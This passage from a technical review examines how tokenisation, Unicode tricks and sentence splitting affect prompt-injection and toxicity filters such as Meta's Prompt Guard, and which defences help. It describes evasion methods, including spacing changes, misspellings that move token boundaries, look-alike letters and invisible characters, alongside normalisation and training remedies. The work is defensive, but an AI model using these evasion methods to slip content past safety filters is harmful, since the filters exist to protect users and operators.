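| Toxicity | WordPiece | 76.05% | 22.93% | 70% |

It barely helped the BPE spam filter and removed only a quarter of the flips in BPE toxicity detection, possibly because the vocabularies mark words differently. WordPiece marks pieces *inside* a word, so a plain "reports" is its normal token for that word, while the BPE models mark the *beginning* of a word, so a plain "reports" is the token for a fragment inside a longer word. A translation that didn't account for this difference would recover the right letters but still give the classifier an unusual token. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe how the program handles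 these marks.

The WordPiece results suggest that the tokeniser is only part of the explanation for TokenBreak. If it were the whole explanation, giving these classifiers Unigram divisions should have brought their flip rates close to zero, but between 23% and 30% of spam and toxicity detections still flipped. Some of these flips come from imperfect translation, since the program splits any missing word again. The rest probably come from the classifiers themselves, which may react to the leftover letters or depend too heavily on a few words.

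Before relying on this workaround, a developer would need to measure its effect on ordinary text. The translated tokens are often non-canonical for the classifier, even when nobody has altered the prompt, and unfamiliar tokens can raise or lower its scores. Schulz and colleagues report no false positive rates, and no detection rates for unaltered text with the workaround in place. It is also unclear whether they searched for new spelling changes against the protected classifiers, as an attacker would, or reused the old ones.

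### What Prompt Guard's redesign gained and lost

Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard come from the DeBERTa family, which Schulz and colleagues recommend for its Unigram tokeniser, but this did not protect the first version. SC World's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports a test by Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence in which that version detected all 450 malicious prompts, but only one after a change of spacing. Unigram can recover a word only if its letters are still together. ChatGPT and Claude understood text with the altered spacing, though they refused the requests.

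Meta changed the tokenisation in version 2. The company's model card says only that the modified tokeniser resists "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, gives the details: the filter deletes every space before Unigram divides the text. If $s(x)$ is the text $x$ without its spaces and $f$ is the filter's score, then

$$s(x) = s(y) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(y)$$

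With this step, two prompts that differ only in their spaces always get the same score. Training could not guarantee that, and the step takes almost no time.

The rule also removes spaces that carry meaning. "The manager is now here" and "The manager is nowhere" both become "Themanagerisnowhere", so the filter can't tell them apart. Unigram then picks the most probable way to split the text. Suppose the log-probabilities are −10 for "nowhere" and −7 each for "now" and "here". "Nowhere" scores higher than "now" plus "here", −10 against −14, so the filter uses "nowhere" for both sentences and gets the first one wrong, even though it was spelled correctly. The target model receives the original spaces and can distinguish the sentences, so the fix for one segmentation mismatch has created another.

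In June 2025, Chester found that such misreadings can lead Prompt Guard 2 to label malicious prompts as benign. He could not show that target models reliably understood these prompts, and Schulz and colleagues say the models often don't, which limits the practical damage.

Recall rose steeply between the two versions, but how much the new tokenisation contributed is unknown. Meta also changed the training data and objective, and it credits the objective for the improvement. Neither the model card nor the account by Chennabasappa and colleagues reports a separate test of the tokeniser. The new tokenisation may also make text harder for the model to process, because the underlying mDeBERTa model was trained on text with spaces, in which most words begin with a marked token. Without spaces, the filter receives mainly unmarked tokens, which the base model learned as parts of longer words. The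 high recall suggests that fine-tuning largely made up for this, at least on Meta's own benchmark.

Discarding a feature of the text is a sound defence when that feature carries little meaning, as with the difference between one space and five. Deleting all spaces also removes word boundaries, which can carry meaning. Before adding such a step, a developer should collect pairs of texts that it makes identical and check whether the two texts in any pair deserve different verdicts.

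### Training on varied divisions

Instead of removing the variation from the input, a developer can train the classifier to tolerate it. Kudo designed Unigram partly for this purpose. In his method, subword regularisation, the tokeniser doesn't always return the most probable division during training. It draws one at random, and better divisions have a higher chance:

$$P(\mathbf{x}_i \mid X) = \frac{P(\mathbf{x}_i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j} P(\mathbf{x}_j)^{\alpha}}$$

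The sum covers the candidate divisions of the text $X$, and the developer chooses $\alpha$. In the earlier example, "the" + "reports" had a log-probability of −13 and "there" + "ports" had −16. The tokeniser would choose the more probable division about 95% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, but only 65% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$. At the lower value, the classifier would often encounter "there" + "ports" in messages about reports and could learn that it means the same as "the" + "reports".

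BPE-dropout does the same for BPE, which has no probabilities to draw from. While dividing a training text, the tokeniser skips each merge with a fixed probability. If it skips the merge that joins "re" and "ports", "reports" stays in two pieces. At a probability of 0 this is ordinary BPE, and higher values produce smaller pieces. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

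The strongest results come from Steger and colleagues, who fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. They then split the same text into tokens chosen to cause errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%. A model trained on splits sampled evenly from all the possible ones still scored 69.6%. Sampling evenly mattered, because an earlier method that favoured some splits over others gave less protection against the worst cases. Their comparisons with BPE-dropout gave consistent results.

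The task probably makes the method look better than it is, because questions about letters get easier when the tokens are smaller. Several of the models trained this way scored higher on randomly divided text than on normal text, by up to 6 percentage points. A safety filter has to recognise meaning, and splitting words doesn't help with that. On more general tasks, as described above, Ghosh and Jyothi found that varied training hardly changed the relative loss.

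The experiment also assumes that an attacker can choose tokens directly, whereas someone who sends text to a filter has to change its letters or spaces. Training on correctly spelled text split in varied ways may help against these changes, because the classifier becomes more familiar with the pieces, but it includes no misspelled words. A developer would probably want to add misspelled and badly formatted examples to the training data.

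Some filters are general language models that developers prompt but don't fine-tune. For these, Steger and colleagues tried putting ten unusually divided examples in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on randomly divided text rose from 71.3% to 75.2% at best on a set of school science questions, and the gain was smaller on several other tests.

Varied training can make a model slightly worse at ordinary text. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) reports that BPE-dropout made a language model 1.40% worse when it ran with its normal vocabulary limit. The paper also tested models with a very different limit, measuring their errors in bits per byte, where lower is better. The ordinary model scored 2.37 and the one trained with BPE-dropout scored 1.93. A third model, trained with several vocabulary limits, scored 1.46, but it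 was 3.44% worse than the ordinary model at the normal limit.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also mentions a few attempts to train for tolerance more directly, by aligning the model's internal representations. No published work appears to test any of these methods on a safety classifier. Such a test would need little compute, since a filter like Prompt Guard 2 is small and the variation affects only its training. Varied training is promising, but its effect on false negatives and false positives is unknown.

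### Reading characters or bytes

A model can also avoid the problem by reading single characters or bytes, so there are no word divisions to disturb. If someone leaves out a letter, the model receives the same sequence with one element missing, whereas a subword tokeniser might return entirely different tokens.

Building words from characters or bytes helps with accidental errors. *CharacterBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that builds each word from its characters. On clean medical text, it beat BERT by less than one point in F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. When 40% of the test words were randomly misspelled, the lead grew to about five points. Training on misspelled text improved both models, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reported 99.9% accuracy on spelling tasks for a byte-level language model trained on a sixteenth as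 much data as Llama 3.1.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), however, found that models which read characters or pieces of words were more vulnerable to misspellings chosen by an attacker than models which read whole words. A word-level model turns every misspelling outside its vocabulary into the same "unknown" token, so an attacker can do little except hide words from it. A character-level model receives a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker has many more chances to find one that works.

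In that study, one chosen error per sentence reduced the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 64.1%, and training on such errors brought it back only to 69.2%. The paper's defence puts a separate model in front of the classifier to recognise the intended words. Like Prompt Guard 2's deletion of spaces, this works by reducing the number of different inputs that can reach the classifier, and it has the same weakness if the first model misidentifies a word.

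Altıntaş and colleagues included one byte-level tokeniser, from Google's ByT5. The model using it lost 22% on average, the same as the Unigram model. It had the smallest loss of the fourteen models on English spelling and grammar errors, at 4%, but lost 14% on English typing errors and similar noise, slightly more than the Unigram model. Byte-level tokenisation therefore does not reliably make a model more robust, even to errors that aren't designed as attacks.

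A filter that reads single bytes also has to process more tokens. ByT5 uses 4.40 tokens for an average English word, compared with 1.23 for the Unigram tokeniser in the same study. An inspection window of 512 tokens would therefore hold about 116 English words instead of 416. It would hold only 66 words in Farsi, where ByT5 uses 7.72 tokens per word. For the same English document, the filter would have to score more than three times as many windows, which would add delay and create more chances of a false alarm.

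Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, shows that developers can reduce this cost enough for production. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a classifier with 102 million parameters that reads bytes and learns how to group them. At each position $i$, it forms blocks of one to four bytes, gives each block size $b$ a weight $P_{b,i}$, and adds up the weighted representations $X_{b,i}$:

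$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\, X_{b,i}$$

The weights at each position add up to 1. The model then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence. Unlike a tokeniser, the model doesn't have to divide the text in only one way. A misspelling should therefore shift the weights somewhat instead of replacing a familiar token with an unrelated one.

On comments from the service's real traffic, the byte-level classifier scored slightly lower in English than a BERT model tailored to the task (.977 against .982, where 1 is perfect). Across twelve languages it averaged .910 against .840, despite having fewer than half as many parameters. Lees and colleagues also report that it matched or outperformed strong competitors on deliberately obfuscated text. This is the closest published evidence for a byte-level safety filter, but it is four years old and concerns toxic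 comments. The result may not carry over to prompt injection, because an attempt to override a model's instructions can consist entirely of polite, ordinary words.

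## What can be cleaned up before the filter reads the text?

A developer can also leave the filter unchanged and use a short program with fixed rules to clean the text before the filter reads it. Cleaning helps when a prompt looks normal on screen but contains unusual characters. It does not correct misspellings in ordinary letters, such as those in the TokenBreak study.

### Why identical-looking text can differ

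Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. A tokeniser works from these numbers, so two texts that look the same can produce different tokens.

In everyday text, the "é" in "café" can be one code point, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, a code point that adds a mark to the letter before it. A no-break space looks like an ordinary space but prevents a line break, and text copied from a PDF often has several spaces in a row.

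Other characters are invisible. The zero-width space marks where a line may break, and similar characters control how letters connect or which direction the text runs. An invisible character inside a word separates letters that the tokeniser would otherwise keep together.

Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, come from different alphabets. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" have different code points, though most fonts draw them alike. Someone could write the whole English word "scope" in Cyrillic letters, an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). (The Consortium is the organisation that maintains the standard.)

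*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokenisers of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa all split words with look-alike letters into fragments. These model families use WordPiece, BPE and Unigram, so switching algorithms doesn't solve the problem.

### What Unicode normalisation repairs

Unicode normalisation rewrites equivalent sequences of characters as one standard sequence. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences stand for the same character and should always look the same, like the two versions of "é". Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as the single character "ﬁ" and the two letters "fi".

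The two forms that matter most for filters are NFC, which uses only canonical equivalence, and NFKC, which uses both kinds. Each takes three steps:

1. Break every character into its parts, so that "é" becomes "e" plus an accent. NFKC also replaces variants such as "ﬁ" at this point.
2. Put the combining marks on each letter into a fixed order. A letter with a dot above and a dot below can arrive with the dots in either order.
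3. Join letters and marks into single characters again wherever the standard provides one.

Much of what a filter needs to clean up lies outside both forms:

| Difference | NFC | NFKC | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent stored with the letter or separately | Repairs | Repairs | |
| Typographic variants, such as "ﬁ" or "¼" | No change | Repairs | |
| No-break space | No change | Repairs | |
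| Zero-width space | No change | No change | Delete it |
| Look-alike letters | No change | No change | Look-alike table |
| Repeated ordinary spaces | No change | No change | Collapse into one |

NFC carries little risk, because it only replaces character sequences with ones that should look identical. NFKC can change the meaning of a text, and the Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so 2⁵, which is 32, becomes 25. It also replaces "¼" with "1/4", so "1¼ cups of flour" becomes "11/4 cups of flour".

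Neither form changes text that contains only ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation), so most English prompts and most program code stay the same.

### Why look-alike letters need their own table

Normalisation does not change look-alike letters because they are different letters, and a Russian text needs its Cyrillic "а". In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026), look-alike letters got 41% of machine-written samples past a program meant to detect them. Normalising with NFKC left that figure at 41%, but a lookup table that converted common look-alikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%.

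The Unicode Consortium publishes a far larger table as part of *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. A program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" of a string. It breaks characters into their parts, deletes invisible ones, replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and breaks the result into parts again. (For text that runs right to left, it first puts the characters in display order.) Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match:

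$$\operatorname{skeleton}(X) = \operatorname{skeleton}(Y)$$

This works well for checking whether a new username imitates an existing one, but the skeleton isn't readable text. The table turns the digit 1 into a lowercase "l", so "11 May" becomes "ll May". The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, which programs compute only to compare with each other. A filter that read skeletons would receive strange text even from ordinary prompts.

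The table also conflicts with NFKC in places. In the blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo points out that the two convert 31 characters differently, so the result depends on which runs first.

### What cleaning restored in nine detectors

The most detailed measurements come from *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, October 2026), which tested nine AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Shill and Nandi altered human-written and machine-written documents in the same ways. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents and kept it fixed. Seven of the detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. The other two are trained classifiers and resemble a small safety filter more closely.

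With invisible characters in the text, the two trained classifiers caught none of the machine-written documents, down from 24% and 23%, and one of the predictability detectors flagged 98% of the human-written ones. Hidden characters might likewise make a safety filter miss attacks or block harmless prompts, depending on its design.

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the documents by deleting invisible characters, converting look-alikes with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC. This restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters to their original bytes. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original. All nine detectors returned to their normal detection rates, and the false positive rate fell from 98% back to 1%.

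Extra spaces were just as easy to remove. Collapsing each run of spaces into one brought detection back to between 90% and 100% of its normal level. One trained classifier, which had caught nothing in the text with extra spaces, recovered to 90%.

For look-alike letters, the researchers compared their own table with the full Unicode table. They used two collections of documents, RAID and DetectRL:

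| Measure | Hand-picked table | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes it converts to ASCII | 47 | 1,861 |
| Substitutions reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substitutions reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection after cleaning, as a share of normal, RAID | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Unaltered RAID documents changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors with more false positives on unaltered text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

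The full table reversed many more substitutions in DetectRL, but the altered documents there also had some words replaced, which no table of letters can undo. In RAID, where only letters had changed, the full table reversed slightly more substitutions but restored detection less well for several detectors. It maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital "I" can come back as a lowercase "l". It also changed about one in seven unaltered documents.

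The comparison probably slightly overstates the false positives caused by the full table, because the version of the cleaning program that used it also repaired extra spaces, apparently by collapsing them. When Shill and Nandi added this step to the hand-picked table, false positives rose for one detector.

### How far the results apply to safety filters

None of these nine detectors is a safety filter, and the study does not directly address prompt injections or jailbreaks. The result still partly applies to safety filters, because texts that are identical after cleaning always get the same score. An invisible character that cleaning removes can therefore no longer affect the verdict. Prompt Guard 2's deletion of spaces works the same way.

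The detection rates and false positive rates don't apply to prompt filters. One odd letter may greatly change the score from a detector that measures how predictable each word is, but barely change the score from a filter that looks for attempts to override instructions. The documents were also in English and at least 30 words long, and many prompts are shorter.

The hand-picked table had an advantage in RAID because it covers the characters that RAID's software substitutes. An attacker can choose others, so the 61.8% in DetectRL is a better guide to how well such a table handles substitutions it wasn't made for.

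Rewording also remains a problem. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, one strong detector's detection rate fell from 74% to 30%, and cleaning restored none of the documents.

Cleaning can also remove useful evidence, since hidden characters scattered through an English sentence are suspicious. Shill and Nandi mention an earlier detector that gives its classifier the difference between the raw and the cleaned text. A safety filter could do the same. The number of invisible characters alone would be a poor reason to block a prompt, because some languages need them.

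### Clean the input, not the training data

Developers can also clean the filter's training data in the same way as its input. Mady and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with their own AI-text detector, which they built on DeBERTa, the same model family as Prompt Guard.

The training data included RAID, which contains the same articles in several altered versions. Cleaning made some of these versions identical to the originals, and routine deduplication then deleted them. A sample of 1,892 texts shrank to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The texts left to train the detector contained no look-alike characters, invisible characters or extra spaces.

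The researchers trained detectors on raw and on cleaned data, then tested each with and without cleaning the input. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each combination caught at a false positive rate of 1%, on 672,000 test texts whose labels the researchers never saw.

| Training data | Input | Texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% |
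| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% |

The detector did worst when it was trained on cleaned text and then given raw text. It caught only 11.05% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with invisible characters. Training on raw data raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%. Cleaning the input as well raised both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

Cleaning the input helped in every comparison, by up to about 15 percentage points, so its benefit is well supported, at least for these alterations. When the input is clean, the advantage of training on raw data is less certain. It was only about two points, while three training runs of one configuration varied by more than ten points even though they differed only in their random starting values. The detectors trained on cleaned data also had fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference.

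Cleaning the input made practically no difference on two other collections of English text, which contained no such alterations. A developer can therefore add this cleaning step to an existing English-language detector at little risk. The same is probably true for a safety filter, though the researchers did not test one.

### What cleaning can damage

Mady and colleagues delete every invisible formatting character, which is reasonable for the English text they tested but wrong for some other languages. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to look right.

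The Consortium recommends allowing these two characters only where a script needs them. In Persian, for example, a non-joiner belongs between letters that would otherwise connect. Latin letters don't connect this way, so a program that follows the rule would delete a non-joiner from an English word and keep it in a Persian one. The Consortium wrote the rule for identifiers such as usernames, so a developer should test it on ordinary prose first.

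Emoji use the zero-width joiner too. The emoji for a woman who works in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop. Without the joiner, the woman and the laptop appear as two separate emoji. The change rarely matters to a filter, but a user who asks a chatbot to edit a message will notice it.

NFC and NFKC usually leave program code unchanged, since most of it is ASCII. Collapsing spaces is riskier. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so collapsing it can change what a program does or stop it from running. The full look-alike table would also damage code, because it turns every digit 1 into a letter.

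Look-alike tables do the most harm to text in non-Latin alphabets. A table that converts Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters turns the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop". In longer Russian words, it would replace only some of the letters, leaving a mix of Cyrillic and Latin that ordinary Russian writing wouldn't contain.

A developer can limit this damage by converting look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* sets out a test for mixed scripts, with an exception for Japanese, which normally combines several. The test still misses some look-alikes, such as an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters, because that word contains only one script.

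A filter that treated any mixture of scripts as an attack would block many ordinary email signatures, since someone might write their surname in Cyrillic and their job title in Latin letters. The Consortium's security profile for email allows mixed scripts and emoji in the display name but restricts the characters in the address itself.

### Normalise, inspect, then pass on the same text

The order of these steps matters as much as the steps themselves. Software developers have known a version of this rule since at least 2006, when MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses added *CWE-180*. The entry describes programs that check their input before converting it to its standard form, and so check one version of the input but use another.

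MITRE gives the example of a program that may open files only in a folder called "/safe_dir/". The program checks that the requested path starts with that name, so it accepts "/safe_dir/../". But the two dots mean "go up one folder", which takes the program outside the permitted folder. The program should work out the path's real location first and check that.

A related entry in the MITRE catalogue, "Validate Before Filter", covers programs that remove characters after the check. Suppose a filter blocks the phrase "free delivery", and a prompt contains that phrase with an invisible character inside "delivery". The filter finds no match. If the application then deletes the invisible character, the target model receives the phrase the filter was supposed to block.

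For an input safety filter, a sensible order is:

1. Assemble the full text that the filter will inspect, and decode any encoded parts once. MITRE warns against decoding twice, because a second round can produce dangerous input after the check.
2. Delete invisible characters, except where a script or an emoji needs them.
3. Apply NFC.
4. Divide the text into inspection windows and score them.
5. Send the target model the same text, with no further changes.

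Deleting invisible characters comes before NFC because an invisible character between a letter and its accent prevents NFC from joining them. Assembling the text comes before both steps because, as the Unicode Consortium explains, joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, for instance if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining accent. Cutting a normalised string leaves the pieces normalised, so the filter can safely divide the text afterwards.

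The last step is easy to break by accident. Prompt Guard 2 deletes spaces only from its own copy, so the target model receives a different version from the one the filter scored. Some tokenisers also normalise text themselves, so the versions will also differ if the target model's tokeniser applies NFKC and the filter's does not.

The list omits NFKC, look-alike tables and collapsed spaces because they can damage the text that the target model receives. To gain their protection, a developer can apply them to a second copy and have the filter score both versions. The application blocks the prompt if either score is above the threshold. Otherwise, it passes the first version to the model exactly as the filter scored it. Neither Shill and Nandi nor Mady and colleagues tested this. It would roughly double the filter's computation, and the second copy would add another chance of a false alarm,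 especially for prompts in Russian or Greek.

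## How do filters find the ends of sentences, and what follows when they get them wrong?

Some filters score a prompt one sentence at a time, so they first have to find where each sentence ends. This step, sentence segmentation, is harder than it looks because full stops also mark abbreviations and initials and, in some languages, follow ordinal numbers.

Take the request "Send the file to Dr. Lee at 5 p.m. Monday." A simple rule ends a sentence at every full stop that comes before a space and a capital letter. It divides this one sentence into three fragments:

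1. Send the file to Dr.
2. Lee at 5 p.m.
3. Monday.

The rule keeps "p.m." together, since no space follows its first full stop, but no fragment contains the action, the recipient and the time.

### Rules with exceptions

The usual fix is to give the program a list of abbreviations after which it doesn't split. *Segment Any Text* (Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues, 2024) names the translation system Moses and the software library spaCy as examples. With "Dr." and "p.m." on the list, the request stays whole. But the program also fails to split "The office closes at 5 p.m. Send the file first.", where one full stop both completes the abbreviation and ends the sentence.

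Lists of abbreviations are never complete, because people keep coining new ones. The gaps matter because abbreviations often make up as much as 30% of the places where a sentence might end, according to *Unsupervised Multilingual Sentence Boundary Detection* (Kiss and Strunk, 2006). Each language also needs its own rules, so someone has to tell the program which language the text is in.

### Learning the abbreviations from the text

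Kiss and Strunk's own method, Punkt (German for "full stop"), learns abbreviations from a large body of unlabelled text, so it needs no list of them. It recognises abbreviations because they almost always have a full stop after them, are usually short, and often have full stops inside them, as "p.m." does.

To measure the first property, the program compares two hypotheses about a word $w$:

$$H_0: P(\bullet \mid w) = \frac{C(\bullet)}{N}, \qquad H_A: P(\bullet \mid w) = 0.99$$

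Here $\bullet$ is a full stop, $C(\bullet)$ is the number of words in the text that end in one, and $N$ is the number of all words. Under $H_0$, a full stop follows $w$ only as often as it follows the average word. Under $H_A$ it follows nearly every time, with 1% left over for typing errors. The score compares how well each hypothesis fits the counts:

$$\log \lambda = -2 \log \frac{P_{\text{binom}}(H_0)}{P_{\text{binom}}(H_A)}$$

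Suppose 5% of all words come before a full stop. If "Dr" occurs 100 times, always with a full stop, it scores about 597. If "file" occurs 100 times, ten of them with a full stop, it scores about −760. The program then adjusts each score for the word's length and any full stops inside it, and treats words with high scores as abbreviations. It treats a full stop after any other word as the end of a sentence.

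A second stage examines each abbreviation where it occurs, since "p.m." may or may not end a sentence. It checks whether the next word starts sentences unusually often. In a German newspaper corpus, "dennoch" ("nevertheless") came straight after a sentence end in 80 of its 231 occurrences, while "ist" ("is") did so in 182 of 9,758, so a word like "dennoch" after an abbreviation suggests a new sentence. If the words on either side of the full stop often occur together, as "Dr." and "Lee" might in a hospital's email, the program counts that as evidence against a boundary.

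Punkt averaged 98.74% accuracy on newspapers in eleven languages, but newspapers are carefully edited, unlike many prompts. The documentation for NLTK, a software library that includes Punkt, warns that its ready-made models may not suit other kinds of text and recommends learning the abbreviations from the text at hand.

Legal documents show how much this can matter. *Precise Legal Sentence Boundary Detection for Retrieval at Scale* (2025) reports a precision of 62.1% for NLTK's Punkt, which means that more than a third of the boundaries it reported were wrong. A version adapted to legal text reached 91.1%. However, F1 rose only from 0.708 to 0.725. Its formula, with $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall (here the share of real boundaries found), is

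$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Solving for $R$ gives a recall of about 82% for the standard version and 60% for the adapted one. The adapted version split in the wrong place much less often but missed more real boundaries. The better choice for a filter depends on how much damage each kind of error does.

### Neural models

Recent models don't need punctuation to find a sentence boundary. *Where's the Point?* (2023) introduced a model that learns from line breaks, which web text already contains, so nobody has to label them. For each character, the model estimates the probability that a line break follows. Line breaks mostly separate paragraphs, but lowering the probability threshold splits the text into sentences.

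Segment any Text (SaT), the successor by Frohmann and colleagues, works on tokens instead of characters, which makes it about three times as fast. Its standard version splits 1,000 sentences in roughly half a second on a consumer graphics card, much less time than it takes to score them. It covers 85 languages and doesn't require the input's language to be specified.

To make SaT less dependent on formatting, Frohmann and colleagues removed all capitals and punctuation from some of its training texts. In others, they doubled or dropped punctuation marks, changed capitals to lowercase, and added or deleted spaces between sentences. They also limited the model's lookahead to 48 tokens because the older model had trouble with short texts such as tweets.

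SaT has its own tokeniser, taken from XLM-RoBERTa, and can place a sentence boundary only at the end of a token. The researchers say this caused no trouble in practice, but they didn't test it on text deliberately altered to move the token boundaries.

A developer could also ask a general language model to split the text. On clean English text, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did this nearly as well as SaT, with an F1 of 95.2 compared with 96.5. But the model has to reproduce the whole text, and it altered 1.5% of the characters in song lyrics despite an instruction not to change anything. A filter that used such a splitter would score a slightly different text from the one the target model receives.

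### How accurate is splitting without punctuation?

The table gives results for the general version of SaT and for versions adapted with up to 10,000 sentences of the same kind of text. The last three rows give the share of short texts in which every boundary was correct, which is a stricter measure than F1.

| Text | Measure | General | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, 81 languages | F1 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
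| Transcribed talks, no punctuation or capitals | F1 | 79.8 | not given |
| Two languages mixed, no punctuation or capitals | F1 | 54.4 | 61.7 |
| Slovene tweets | All correct | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Serbian tweets | All correct | 72.9% | 89.1% |
| Pairs of spoken sentences, no punctuation or capitals | All correct | 41.7% | 56.8% |

An F1 of about 80 on unpunctuated talks was slightly higher than the winners' scores in the competition that supplied the talks, but it still leaves many errors for a filter that relies on every boundary. Older programs do worse. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) notes that several common ones often miss the boundary between two sentences when no punctuation separates them, even if their design doesn't depend on punctuation.

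Newer work on Arabic suggests that words alone aren't enough to find sentence boundaries. In *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions* (2026), a method that used only typical words found between 29% and 49% of the boundaries in unpunctuated text, depending on the setting. A trained model did best when it could use both words and punctuation. Dropping punctuation at random during training, one of the techniques behind SaT, did not help this model on punctuated text. A simple method based on punctuation patterns in the training texts scored 4 points higher than SaT in one punctuated setting and about the same in the other, so a neural model isn't always the better choice.

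### Lists, code, chat and other scripts

Ordinary prompts contain plenty of text that isn't in sentences, such as lists, which splitters treat inconsistently. Informatica's *Chunking methods*, the documentation for a tool that divides documents, explains that the tool counts a list item as a sentence if it starts with a number or letter, even without a full stop. If the item starts with a bullet point or a dash, the tool relies on punctuation to find where the sentence ends. Replacing the numbers with bullet points in a ten-item shopping list with no full stops can therefore turn ten pieces into one.

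In program code, full stops mostly connect names, as in "report.save", and no space follows them. The simple rule from the start of this section would therefore treat a long program as a single sentence. A rule that ignored spaces would split it at every full stop, and neither result corresponds to a meaningful unit of code. In chat messages, many people press return instead of typing a full stop, so sentence boundaries disappear if the filter collapses line breaks before it splits the text.

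Many languages don't use the Latin full stop. Chinese and Japanese use "。", which a rule has to list separately. LlamaIndex's *SentenceSplitter*, part of a library that connects language models to documents, has a backup rule that includes this character and the wide question and exclamation marks common in Chinese and Japanese text, but not the ordinary "?" and "!". NFKC normalisation turns the wide marks into the ordinary ones, so applying it before this rule would make the rule miss some sentence boundaries. The rule also lacks "।", the mark that traditionally ends a Hindi sentence.

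Thai normally has no mark for the end of a sentence. SaT reached an F1 of only 72.9 in Thai, compared with 88.9 in Chinese and 90.3 in Hindi.

### Which products check prompts sentence by sentence?

According to IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, the guardrails in its watsonx service split both the prompt and the model's answer into sentences and score each one for harmful language. IBM says the service replaces a harmful sentence with a notice and leaves the rest. A missed boundary therefore affects what the target model receives. If a customer writes "your driver is a fool where is my parcel" and the filter treats it as one sentence, it may delete the question along with the insult.

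LLM Guard, an open-source set of filters from Protect AI, lets the developer choose whether to score each sentence or the full text. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* describes both modes and uses the sentence mode in its example. The example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* uses the full text, with a note that changing the mode might improve accuracy, especially on longer prompts. Protect AI's *Changelog* says that the company added sentence matching "for better accuracy" and that it makes the scanners slower, but gives no figures. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, reports that Protect AI has since archived LLM Guard and no longer maintains it.

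Google Cloud gives a limit of 65,536 tokens for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks with Model Armor. Developers can't tell from this limit how the service divides the text within it.

Several other products wait for a certain amount of text, but they do so while the target model is writing its answer. This is output filtering, and it says little about how the same product handles a prompt:

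- **Guardrails AI.** By default, the filters in this open-source framework wait for about a sentence of output before they check it, as Guardrails AI's *Streaming* explains. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* describes a filter for output that works by sentence unless the developer changes the setting. It requires NLTK, so it may well use Punkt.
- **NeMo Guardrails.** NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default of 200 tokens per check, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous check. NVIDIA says the overlap lets the filter evaluate a sentence that spans two checks, but this holds only if no more than 50 tokens of the sentence fall in the earlier one. In the default setting, the user also receives each piece of text before the filter has checked it.
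- **Amazon Bedrock.** The service holds back parts of the answer until it has scanned them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters. The request to send Dr. Lee a file has 42, so many sentences will run past the end of an interval.

### Too many pieces

When a filter splits a text too finely, each piece loses context. Even a correct split can have this effect. Any good splitter will divide the safety notice "Never do the following. Disable the alarm." into two sentences, but the second, scored alone, looks like an instruction to do what the notice forbids. If the filter bases its verdict on the highest score, it may block the harmless notice, and a more accurate splitter wouldn't prevent this.

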